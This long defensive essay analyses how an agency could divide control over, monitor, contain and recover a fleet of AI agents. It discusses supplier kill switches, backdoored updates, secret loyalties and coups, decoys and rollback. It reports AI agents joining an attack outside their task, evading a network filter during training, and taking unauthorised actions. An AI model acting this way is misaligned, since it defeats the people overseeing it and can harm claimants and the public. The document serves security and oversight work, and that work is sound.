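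All of these limits make cooperation between agents harder. Wu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which defences that slowed the spread of malicious instructions also made agents worse at working together. This would have little effect on the agency's work, because most claims stay in the office that received them.

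## Who can change or switch off every copy

An outsider has to break into something before changing the agent in all 400 benefits offices. Some people at head office and at the model's supplier can do it as part of their ordinary work. Control over a fleet consists of four powers:

- changing how the agents behave, through new weights, code, system prompts or settings;
- reading what the sites do, through logs, stored requests or remote access;
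- withdrawing the service, by cancelling credentials, stopping servers or ending a contract;
- deciding who holds the other powers, by appointing administrators, issuing keys and signing contracts.

A person can hold one of these powers without the others. For example, a network engineer who can disconnect every office may be unable to open any case files. The power to decide who holds the other powers is easy to overlook because its holder never has to use the system. A chief executive without a login can still replace a release officer who refuses to sign an update.

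### Who holds the powers at the agency

| Power | Hosted model | Local copies with a live connection | Disconnected copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing behaviour | The supplier's engineers for the model, head office for the system prompt | Head office's release staff, and the supplier's engineers if they manage the servers | Head office prepares the change, but local staff decide when to install it |
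| Reading | The supplier's staff with access to stored requests, and head office | Head office, through logs and remote support | Local staff, and head office if somebody brings it the logs |
| Withdrawing | The supplier or head office, at once | Whoever issues the login tokens or can stop the servers | Local staff |
| Deciding who holds the rest | The supplier's managers, and the agency's for its own accounts | Mainly the agency's managers | The agency's managers, with more say for local ones |

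The table describes what people can do, which may be more than the contract allows. For example, a supplier that hosts the system can promise never to read claimants' letters, but it could still read them because they pass through its computers.

A safeguard against theft can also give head office more power. If head office releases the key that decrypts the weights each time an office's server restarts, it can switch off any office's copy by withholding the key. A supplier can do much the same to a copy at a disconnected office by building in a licence that expires every year.

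### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US government argued in two courts about who could change or switch off the copies of Claude used by the US military. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow any lawful use. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that decisions about war belong to officials accountable to the president and the people. In its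 view, a supplier that can withhold or alter important technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it, though the government later conceded that it had no legal basis for the ban. The Pentagon formally applied the supply chain risk label in early March under two laws. Anthropic sued on 9 March.

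In its first response to Anthropic's lawsuit, the government argued that Anthropic could try to disable its technology or alter the model's behaviour before or during military operations if it felt that the military was crossing its "red lines". The Washington Examiner quotes the response in *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*.

Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic, complained that one of its executives had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael wrote that the questioning raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department that the company did not object to that use.

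Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, replied in a sworn declaration that "Anthropic has never had the ability to cause Claude to stop working," as quoted in *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026). AIChief reports that he described a disconnected system run by a contractor, with no kill switch or backdoor. Any update would need approval from both the government and the cloud provider, according to LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Sabotage Claims Disputed in Court Filing* (2026).

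According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not alter the model, shut it down or see the department's prompts after delivery. A monitoring program scored prompts for risk, but it could not block anything and Anthropic could not see the scores. The two prohibitions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Much of this account comes from an Anthropic executive, but the government offered no evidence against it.

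The government then changed its argument. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. The government's lawyers eventually told the court that the department's real concern was a "poisoned" update, not access to the running model.

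In this dispute, the customer carried out the large-scale switch-off. Within about a week of Trump's order, the General Services Administration had announced the suspension of all Anthropic models on the AI service it runs for other agencies, the Office of Personnel Management had blocked Claude, and the Treasury had removed it. Trump and Hegseth did not need access to the model themselves, because they could give orders to the people who had access.

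### What the two courts decided

On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law at issue defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system. The court held that this covers only covert acts, not open insistence on contract terms. It found no reason to suspect that Anthropic would sabotage its model. It also ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

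The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit heard the case under the other law. In April it refused to suspend the ban during the case because it was reluctant to manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled 2–1 for the government.

FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product. According to the National Law Review (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, whatever the company's motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic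 From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that this reasoning applies even if Anthropic has no access to a model after deployment.

The majority did not need to find a kill switch, because Anthropic shapes each new version through training and the department could not use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber", a phrase Bot Mutiny quotes from the majority. Katsas had made the same point at the hearing in May, saying that AI would be totally different in three months, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*.

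Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that the law covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, because it mentions manipulation alongside sabotage and malicious functions. She warned that under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

The National Law Review article advising contractors argues that the ruling could reach far beyond Anthropic. A company that can cut off a customer's online software for non-payment could count as a supply chain risk, and so could a developer that can send out updates. If that is right, the law could cover almost any supplier of a centrally run AI system. The judges considered only Anthropic's case, so this remains a prediction.

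Both rulings can stand because the laws differ. On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case because it had reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018.

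### What remains after the connection is cut

Cutting a model's connection to its supplier stops the supplier from changing the model, reading prompts or shutting it down remotely, but doesn't affect behaviour trained into the weights before delivery. A model trained to refuse a certain task will still refuse it on a disconnected server, and local staff can't delete the refusal as they could delete a line of code.

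Restrictions can also cause problems unintentionally. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and the California court found no sign of malice. The benefits agency could have similar trouble if its model refused to process letters describing violence, which is the whole basis of some claims.

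A disconnected customer also has to decide whether to accept each new version. According to Ramasamy, nobody can update a Claude model like conventional software. Anthropic has to train a new model, which replaces the old one. Before approving each new model, the department and its cloud providers test it with prompts that resemble real work.

Such tests should detect a model that often refuses a necessary task, but they are much less likely to detect hidden behaviour with a rare trigger, for the same reasons that backdoors are hard to find. Anthropic first planned a hidden restriction for Claude Fable 5, which shows that a supplier can design a restriction that customers would struggle to detect.

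The D.C. Circuit's majority was therefore right that a supplier without a kill switch still has power over what the next version will do. But every model supplier has this power, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's remaining argument was that it trusted Anthropic less than other suppliers. The government's lawyer told the appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines".

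### The change to Grok's instructions

A supplier's managers may not know what their staff are doing with these powers. On 14 May 2025, Grok, an xAI chatbot that answers users on the social network X, began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects, including baseball.

xAI explained in a public statement the next day that somebody had changed the system prompt of Grok on X without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. xAI had a review process for changes to the prompt, but this change had bypassed it. The company did not name the person, though its promise of tighter rules for employees suggests that it was one of them.

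Grok took its instructions on X from one prompt, so a single edit could affect replies to any user there. An outside attacker with access to stored prompts could also have made such an edit. People noticed within hours because Grok raised the subject almost everywhere. If the edit had told Grok to describe one politician slightly more favourably, they might not have noticed for months.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, to add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and to have a team watch for bad answers around the clock. These measures did not prevent another failure in July 2025, when Grok praised Hitler in replies on X. xAI blamed an update that had brought back outdated instructions for about 16 hours. That was apparently an accident, but it reached users through the same kind of text.

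### Secret loyalties

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers a far more serious danger, that a small group could use AI to seize control of a country. Coups have always needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, officials can ignore orders, and anyone involved can leak the plan. If AI systems do most of the soldiers' and officials' work, the plotters need far fewer people.

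The benefits agency could face a smaller version of the problem. Suppose a minister secretly wants to delay payments in districts that voted for the opposition. If the plan needs help from staff in all 400 offices, and each office independently has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does is 98%. If three people at head office can carry it out by editing the system prompt, and each has the same 1% chance of exposing it, the chance is 3%. If each office or person instead had a 20% chance of exposing it, the chance of exposure would be practically 100% with the 400 offices and 49% with the three people.

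Davidson and his co-authors worry about AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, about a few people having exclusive access to the most capable systems, and about secret loyalties, which are the most relevant to a fleet. A secretly loyal system works normally for its users but serves somebody else's interests when it gets the chance. A senior person at an AI company could train such a loyalty into the master version, and governments and armies might then install copies themselves. AI systems that help build their successors could also pass the loyalty on.

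The argument assumes that AI systems will match or exceed top human experts in fields such as military strategy and hacking, and that governments will rely on them with little supervision. It also assumes that a few insiders could plant a loyalty in these systems without colleagues noticing, and that the loyalty would survive testing and further training.

The evidence for the last assumption is limited, because the backdoors in the poisoning experiments caused only simple behaviour. A secretly loyal system would have to work out what would help its master, and when to hide its loyalty, in situations its trainers had not foreseen. That is probably much harder to train, and a complicated plan leaves more chances for a mistake that exposes it.

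There is better evidence that people shouldn't count on AI systems to refuse a harmful plan. Most of the OpenAI agents whose reasoning METR examined joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognised that it was outside their task. Instances of one model are also more likely to all decide the same way than a group of soldiers, some of whom may refuse an order that others obey.

This uniformity could also prevent abuse. If a supplier successfully trains its model to refuse to help with a coup, every instance should refuse, including those working for the president. But the supplier then has more say over what the government can do, which is what the Pentagon objected to. Removing the restriction would protect the government from its supplier, but the public would then depend more on the government's restraint.

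### Copies reset to a tested state

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) discusses how someone might keep many copies of an emulation loyal. An emulation is a hypothetical program that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. Copies would diverge as they had different experiences. To prevent this, a controller could test one saved state thoroughly, start every copy from it, and restore the copies to it before their loyalties could change.

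Shulman argues that competition would favour groups of copies whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such a group would work together better than ordinary people can. It could therefore be a greater threat to everyone else's values, but it might also be better at solving problems that require cooperation.

The method relies on the saved state behaving in use as it did in the tests. It also protects only against drift that occurs after the state is saved, so if that state already contains a secret loyalty, every reset restores it.

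Unlike Shulman's emulations, a present-day fleet usually runs on weights that stay fixed while the model is in use, and mainly the agents' memory changes. Head office could start every agent each morning with the approved prompt and an empty memory, which would remove any text a claimant had planted there. The agents would also lose every legitimate note, such as a claimant's request for letters in large print, unless caseworkers had recorded it in the case file.

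### The case for keeping a strong centre

Taking powers away from the centre also makes a dangerous system harder to stop. Suppose a fault makes the agent draft two wrong payments an hour in each of 400 offices. If head office can stop every agent within five minutes, the agents will draft about 67 wrong payments (400 × 2 × 5/60). If ten staff have to telephone the offices instead, at three minutes a call, they will take two hours to reach all 400. The agents will run for another hour on average and draft about 800 wrong payments in total.

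OpenAI used this kind of central control in September 2026. On 20 September, an agent in a training run evaded a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then announced a pause in all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

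OpenAI did not need to persuade hundreds of separate operators to do the same. However, news reports described the announcement mainly as a pause in training, so it provides little evidence of how quickly a supplier could stop its customers' agents, or how much trouble this would cause them.

The central operator can also reverse a bad change everywhere at once, as xAI could with Grok's prompt. Anthropic could not do this with the models it had supplied to the Pentagon. If it had discovered a dangerous fault, it could only have warned the Pentagon and offered a new version. It also had no direct way to know whether anyone was breaking its two rules.

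### Ways to divide the powers

No single remedy limits all the powers:

| Remedy | Changing behaviour | Reading | Withdrawing service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint approval by supplier and site | Prevents either from acting alone | Helps if it covers access to logs | Prevents a one-sided shutdown, but can delay an urgent one |
| Keys held by the site | Lets the site refuse an update | Protects stored records | Prevents a lockout by withholding those keys |
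| Public change log | Reveals recorded changes | Helps only if it records who read what | Reveals a shutdown but does not prevent it |
| Outside audit | May find hidden changes | May find improper access | Can check who is able to do it |

Under joint approval, the approvers have different employers, so one manager cannot order both to agree, as could happen if two release officers at head office had to sign an update. According to LLMBase, the Pentagon's arrangement required approval from both the government and the cloud provider.

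Approval helps only if the approvers understand the change. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that somebody at the supplier attempts a harmful change. If the agency's reviewers would notice 90% of harmful changes to the system prompt but only 10% of harmful changes to the weights, approval would reduce the yearly risk to 0.1% for prompt changes but only to 0.9% for new weights.

The agency and the supplier could agree that either may stop the agents alone, but that the stop ends after 24 hours unless the other consents. Requiring both to approve a stop would be dangerous, because one might be asleep or refuse to believe the warning. Caseworkers would handle urgent claims by hand during a stop. The time limit would keep the supplier from threatening a long shutdown to win a contract dispute. But the agents would start again after a day if head office wrongly dismissed a real danger.

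Sites can limit the centre's power more directly by holding their own keys. If an office encrypts its stored records with a key that only it holds, the supplier can keep backups without being able to read them. If each update also needs the office's signature, nobody can install one remotely against the office's wishes. But any of the 400 offices can lose its keys, and some will put off urgent fixes. If the supplier hosts the model, it usually has to decrypt each letter to process it, and it can still switch off its servers.

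A public change log, such as xAI's collection of Grok prompts, lets outsiders examine official changes. It doesn't prove that the published prompt is the one in use, and somebody who secretly edits the live prompt is unlikely to update the public copy. The agency also couldn't publish its rules for identifying fraud, but it could publish a hash of each prompt and give the full text to an auditor, who could check that the text matches the hash.

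Outside auditors can examine training data, access records and lists of keyholders that the public can't see. Davidson and his co-authors recommend checking models for secret loyalties. Because backdoors are hard to find in finished weights, auditors should also examine the training process, where a plot is more likely to leave records and witnesses. Auditors who visit once a year would not catch a prompt that somebody changed and restored overnight, unless the system kept a log that this person could not alter.

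All of these arrangements are fragile if one person can appoint the approvers, dismiss the auditors and issue new keys. The agency could give an outside body, such as the national audit office, one of the root keys that control the list of trusted signers. If any two of three root keys can change the list, a chief executive who controls the two keys inside the agency can still act alone, so the outside signature would have to be compulsory. The audit office could then delay a legitimate change, such as replacing a stolen key, so the agency and the audit office would need to agree in advance on a deadline for the office to respond.

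## Containing a compromise and recovering from it

Audits and outside keyholders make misuse of the centre less likely, but some attack or mistake will probably get past them eventually. The benefits agency therefore has to limit the damage one failure can do and plan how it would recover.

### Ten groups of 40 offices

Head office could divide the 400 offices into ten groups of 40. Each group would have its own servers, database, administrators and keys, and a credential from one group would not work in another. An intruder who took over a group's servers could then reach 40 offices instead of 400.

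Dividing the offices into groups leaves the average damage unchanged. If each group's servers have a 1% chance of a break-in each year, the expected number of affected offices is 10 × 0.01 × 40 = 4, the same as for one shared set of servers with a 1% chance. The chance of at least one break-in rises from 1% to almost 10%. But a break-in at one group leaves 360 offices working, and they can take over urgent claims from the other 40. This is easier if each group contains offices from several regions, so that an affected office has working neighbours. However, more claimants will then move between groups, so more handover notes will cross group boundaries.

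The boundaries must cover tools and data as well as networks. NIST, the US standards institute, held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants discussed how isolating one machine may not stop a compromised agent, because the agent can act through other connected services. If all ten groups use one document store with one shared key, an intruder in one group can reach the documents of all ten.

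TechInformed reports that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a registry of trusted agents and keys and denying access to any not listed. If each group had its own registry, head office could shut out a compromised group by removing its entries.

The agency would have to pay for ten sets of servers and install every fix ten times. To save on salaries, it might let the same three administrators manage all the groups, which would undo much of the separation between them. Grouping also doesn't protect against a compromised master version, which every group installs, or a letter that fools every copy of the model.

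### What an agent may do without approval

A line in the system prompt that forbids large payments is a weak limit, because an intruder who controls the agent can get around it. The payments system should enforce the limit itself, by adding up the payments made with each office's credential.

The agency could let the agent read the files for the claim it is handling and draft ordinary payments for one caseworker to release. A second caseworker would have to approve any payment above $1,000. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also call for human approval of high-impact actions, according to InfoCom's *Τα AI agents μπαίνουν στο επίκεντρο των κανόνων κυβερνοασφάλειας* (2026). If each office has five such payments a day and each takes five minutes to check, the second approval would take 167 hours a day across the agency, or about 22 full-time jobs.

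Each office also needs a daily limit on payments. Suppose an office pays out an average of $40,000 a day, with a standard deviation of $5,000, and head office sets the limit at $50,000. If the daily totals follow a normal distribution, legitimate payments will exceed the limit on about 2.3% of days. Among 400 offices, that is about nine a day, and somebody has to approve each excess. A limit of $55,000 would reduce this to about one office every two days, but a thief could take 10% more.

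Payment limits do not stop an intruder from copying case files. They also allow a patient thief to take small sums for months.

### The largest loss before discovery

The most an attacker can take before somebody discovers the fraud is

L = n × c × d

where n is the number of offices the attacker can use, c is the daily limit per office and d is the number of working days until discovery. With a limit of $50,000:

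| What the attacker controls | Offices | One day | Five days | 51 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site's credential | 1 | $50,000 | $250,000 | $2.55 million |
| One group | 40 | $2 million | $10 million | $102 million |
| The master version | 400 | $20 million | $100 million | $1.02 billion |

These are worst cases, in which caseworkers approve every fraudulent payment and the fraud uses up the whole limit.

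The 51 days match a real delay. An executive of the security company Mitiga writes in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that a false tip an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, about 51 of them working days. Payment fraud on the scale in the table would probably be noticed much sooner, because claimants complain when their money doesn't arrive.

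If someone steals a site credential, the office's daily limit matters most. The group boundary makes no difference because the credential gives access to only one office.

For a compromised group, the boundary matters most. Without it, the same intruder could take ten times as much.

If an attacker compromises the master version, the daily limit helps only if it is outside that version and under different administrators. Otherwise the attacker can remove it with a malicious update. Group boundaries help only if head office updates the groups one at a time. If one group receives the malicious update each day and staff discover the fraud at the end of the fifth day, the attacker has 15 group-days of access (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) instead of 50, which reduces the largest loss from $100 million to $30 million. A backdoor that stays inactive until every group has the update defeats this precaution.

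A national limit would help more. The agency normally pays out $16 million a day. If the offices' totals vary independently, the standard deviation of the national total is $100,000 (5,000 × √400), so head office could set a national limit of $16.2 million. With office limits alone, a thief could add $10,000 in every office, or $4 million a day, without displacing any genuine payments. With the national limit, the thief could add only about $200,000 before some claimants went unpaid. In practice the totals rise and fall together around holidays, so the limit would have to be higher.

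### Monitoring that does not use the same model

A monitor built on the agent's own model would tend to miss the letters that fool the agent. A safer check compares records that the agent cannot edit, such as the bank's list of payments and the caseworkers' list of approved claims. The Mitiga executive similarly advises organisations to treat an agent's report of its own actions as unverified and rely on logs made by the systems it acts on.

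Head office can also plant decoys. NIST, the NSA and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, suggest placing them where an agent will find them only if it leaves its permitted area, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. At the benefits agency, the decoys could be files on invented claimants. Suppose an office has 20,000 files and one in 1,000 is a decoy. An intruder who copies 400 files a day at random has a 33% chance of opening a decoy on the first day and an 86% chance within five days. An intruder looking for one particular person's file will almost certainly not open a decoy.

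False alarms are the main drawback. The offices handle 80,000 letters a day, so a monitor that wrongly flags one in 1,000 produces 80 false alarms a day. If each takes 15 minutes, staff spend 20 hours a day on them.

An alarm is also useless until somebody acts on it. Thapa and colleagues argue that operators should measure the time from the start of unsafe behaviour to effective containment, including the time people take to interpret the alarm and decide what to do. Florian Roth of Nextron Systems, quoted in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), says that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a working system offline "can still take an hour".

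An automated attacker could use up an office's $50,000 in minutes. If the agency sent the day's payments in one batch every evening, staff would have several hours to cancel them, though claimants would wait a little longer for their money. Delaying payments this way follows the advice of the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*.

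### Working without the agent

Head office will hesitate to switch the agent off if doing so would leave claimants unpaid. The offices therefore need a manual procedure, with forms, telephone numbers and access to case files that do not depend on the agent or its login system.

Suppose an office has six caseworkers, and each needs 20 minutes to handle a letter by hand. In a seven-hour day they can handle 126 of the 200 letters that usually arrive, so the backlog grows by 74 a day. If 40 of the letters are urgent, two caseworkers can handle all of those, so nobody has to go hungry.

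The manual procedure will work only if staff practise it. A practice day every three months would delay about 300 letters per office each year, but it would teach new staff to decide a claim without reading the agent's draft first. Manual work keeps payments going during an attack, but it doesn't recover stolen files or money.

In October 2026, five national cyber security agencies issued guidance on what happens when an organisation runs out of AI capacity. They recommended manual fallbacks for critical infrastructure and suggested spreading work across several AI providers, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance*.

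### Stopping the spread and keeping the evidence

Suppose a caseworker in office 212 finds three payments to the same bank account, and head office suspects the latest update.

Head office should first stop all updates, including automatic downloads of libraries. This takes one decision and protects any offices that have not yet installed the suspect version. It also blocks legitimate fixes, so the freeze should be as short as possible.

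The next step is to cut or narrow the live connections. The NSA and its partners advised organisations in 2024 to be able to cut all inbound connections to an AI system in a major incident. Cutting every connection would stop the offices from sending logs, and some products shut down without a connection. Head office could instead block incoming commands, cancel the agents' permission to make payments, and let the offices continue to send logs. It should give these instructions by telephone if the intruder may control its management system. It should also block any credentials it knows are stolen at this stage, even though it can't safely issue new ones yet.

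Staff then have to preserve evidence before they repair anything. Restarting a server erases its working memory, so they should disconnect an infected machine from the network and leave it switched on. An AI system may respond differently to the same letter the next time, which makes incidents hard to reproduce. Investigators therefore need the exact letter, system prompt, retrieved files, stored memories, settings and version number. They can compare the hash of each office's weights with the approved hash and save only the files that differ, instead of all 400 copies.

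### Why going back to the previous version is not enough

The quickest repair is to reinstall last month's version. This works for an honest mistake in an update, but after an attack it can leave several problems in place:

- malware elsewhere on the server, which reinstalling the agent doesn't remove;
- stolen credentials, which still open the agency's systems;
- planted text in the agents' memories;
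- altered records, such as a claimant's bank account number;
- the original flaw, or the backdoor itself, if last month's version already contained it.

Each server therefore needs a complete rebuild from a clean base. Help Net Security reported that StepSecurity gave the same advice after the attack on agent-framework. Users of agent-framework were lucky that researchers could name the last clean version.

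### Choosing a clean version

The NSA and its partners recommend keeping an encrypted copy and a hash of every release where nobody can tamper with them, and storing the decryption keys elsewhere. But their advice to return to the "last known good state" doesn't explain how to tell when a backdoor was added, and "known good" may only mean that nobody has found the problem yet.

If investigators have found the trigger, they can try it on old releases to find the first one that contains the backdoor. Suppose the archive holds 64 releases, and every release after the first bad one is also bad. Investigators test one in the middle, rule out half of the releases, and repeat, so they find the first bad one after testing six releases. If the trigger works only 30% of the time, they need to try it 13 times on each release they test to reduce the chance of missing the backdoor to about 1% (0.7^13).

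Without the trigger, investigators have to rely on the history of the break-in. The intruder may have been there before the earliest trace they find. Suppose the agency releases one version a month, and investigators think the backdoor is equally likely to have arrived with any of the last twelve. Going back three releases then gives a 25% chance of a clean version, and going back nine gives 75%. Going back twelve is safe if the investigators are right about the year, but the agency would lose a year of security fixes and the current benefit rates.

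Head office can avoid part of this dilemma by treating the components separately. Developers can start from the year-old code and review each later change before reapplying it on a new build machine. One person can read the entire system prompt in an afternoon. For the weights, the agency has to return to the supplier's original file and repeat its own fine-tuning without the suspect examples. If the supplier's file contains the backdoor, so does every release built from it, and the agency needs a different model.

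The NSA and its partners recommend that an organisation fully evaluate the accuracy, performance and security of a different version of a model before putting it into service. An evaluation may still miss a backdoor, so the choice of version will partly be a guess. Tight payment limits would reduce the money lost if the chosen version has a backdoor.

### Credentials, memories and reconnection

Head office should give a server new credentials only once it is clean, because an intruder still on the server could steal the new ones too. Replacing the credentials at every office takes 100 working hours, at 15 minutes per office.

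Replacing a password or key does not necessarily cancel tokens already obtained with it, as StepSecurity warned users of agent-framework. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder told Help Net Security that a build system able to request new tokens "is itself a credential". Head office therefore has to cancel existing tokens separately and check which machines may request new ones.

Staff must also check the agents' memories and stored instructions. A search for the planted sentence will miss rephrased copies, and an agent that checks its own memory for planted instructions might follow them. If each office has 5,000 stored notes, there are two million, too many for people to read. The safest course is to delete every note written since the earliest possible date of the attack and rebuild the useful ones from the case files. Caseworkers should also phone claimants whose bank details changed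 during that period.

Head office can then reconnect the offices in stages. According to The Vanguard USA, NIST and its partners recommend first checking that monitoring, logging, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work. The agency could begin with four offices that draft payments under a $5,000 daily limit, then reconnect one whole group, then the rest. If waiting keeps 360 offices working by hand for another ten days, their combined backlog grows by about 266,000 letters.

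### Official guidance since 2024

The 2024 guidance from the NSA and its partners is for organisations that run somebody else's AI systems on their own premises or in a private cloud. It is a good starting point for offices with local copies, but the agencies did not write it for customers of a hosted model.

Edwards (2026), in *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*, reports that CISA and its allies added guidance in 2025 on AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners followed in May 2026 with guidance on AI agents, which makes more than 100 recommendations in 30 pages. Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems* notes that the May guidance lists poor segmentation, or weak separation between parts of a system, among the design risks.

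On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for AI incidents. The agencies use the term "super intelligence" because an executive order requires US agencies to use it instead of "artificial intelligence" (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*).

These practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents, though they can also apply to organisations that use such agents. They cover agents that break their operator's rules without anyone instructing them to. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies treat an agent's action as instructed if it follows a planted letter or a backdoor, so they don't count it as a control incident. Most of the attacks the benefits agency has to fear would therefore be excluded, although it could use the same shutdown and recovery steps.

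The Mitiga executive criticises this definition and complains that the recommended monitoring leaves out the identities and access tokens that agents act through. Mitiga sells security services, so it has an interest in finding gaps, but this gap matters for a fleet whose offices all depend on such tokens.

### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, binds manufacturers that sell software and connected devices in the EU. From 11 September 2026, they must give authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product or that a severe incident has affected its security. They must send a fuller notification within 72 hours.

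The Act's main duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to keep a list of software components and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. They must also separate security updates from new features where feasible, which would let the agency install an urgent fix without accepting new behaviour. The Act would cover a product the agency buys, but probably not a system it builds for its own offices. It also leaves out many purely hosted services.

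The Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks and other financial companies since January 2025. They must keep a register of their technology suppliers, consider the danger of depending too heavily on one, and have a tested plan for leaving any supplier that supports a critical function. When they restore data from their own backups, they must use systems that are physically and logically separate from the originals.

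EU supervisors can also designate a technology supplier as critical to the financial sector and inspect it. They named the first 19 in November 2025, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The supervisors can fine a supplier that refuses to cooperate with an investigation, but they can only recommend changes to its security. As a last resort, national authorities can order banks to stop using the supplier. These rules don't cover benefits agencies, but an agency could write the same exit plans and inspection rights into its contracts.

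### Evidence that containment works

Some experimental evidence supports individual measures. For example, isolating the agents' tools stopped AgentWorm in its testbed. There is much less evidence about whole systems. Of the 226 sources in Thapa and colleagues' review, only 23 dealt with the spread of failures between systems and 35 with organisations' ability to respond. They also describe plans for responding to AI incidents as immature.

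According to the Mitiga executive, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October 2026 in which agents took unauthorised actions, and about half affected somebody outside the company. These cases do not show how often containment succeeds, because companies have less reason to report an agent that stayed inside its limits.

To learn how much precautions would help, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over five years, first with no additional precautions and then with "pragmatic" ones. The experts rated severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers.

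The experts expected precautions to reduce average severity by 0.36 to 0.53 points, depending on the risk. Each point represents roughly a hundredfold difference in financial loss, so the median reduction of 0.44 points, taken literally, would make a typical loss seven or eight times smaller. With precautions, the estimated chance of a catastrophe fell from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and it remained at least 5% for all 24 risks.

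These figures are opinions about a loosely described scenario. Saeri and colleagues did not specify the precautions or ask which ones would work, so the study can't show whether the agency should spend its money on groups, payment limits or practice days. The experts also rated only risks in their own fields, which may have made them more pessimistic. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do.

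The experts' written comments on the security of AI systems are more relevant to the agency's problem. One expert expected that signed software, strong isolation and practising for incidents would make the worst outcomes less likely, but that substantial incidents would remain common because organisations are adopting AI so quickly. Another thought that only external safeguards can protect against prompt injection, and that these will sometimes fail.
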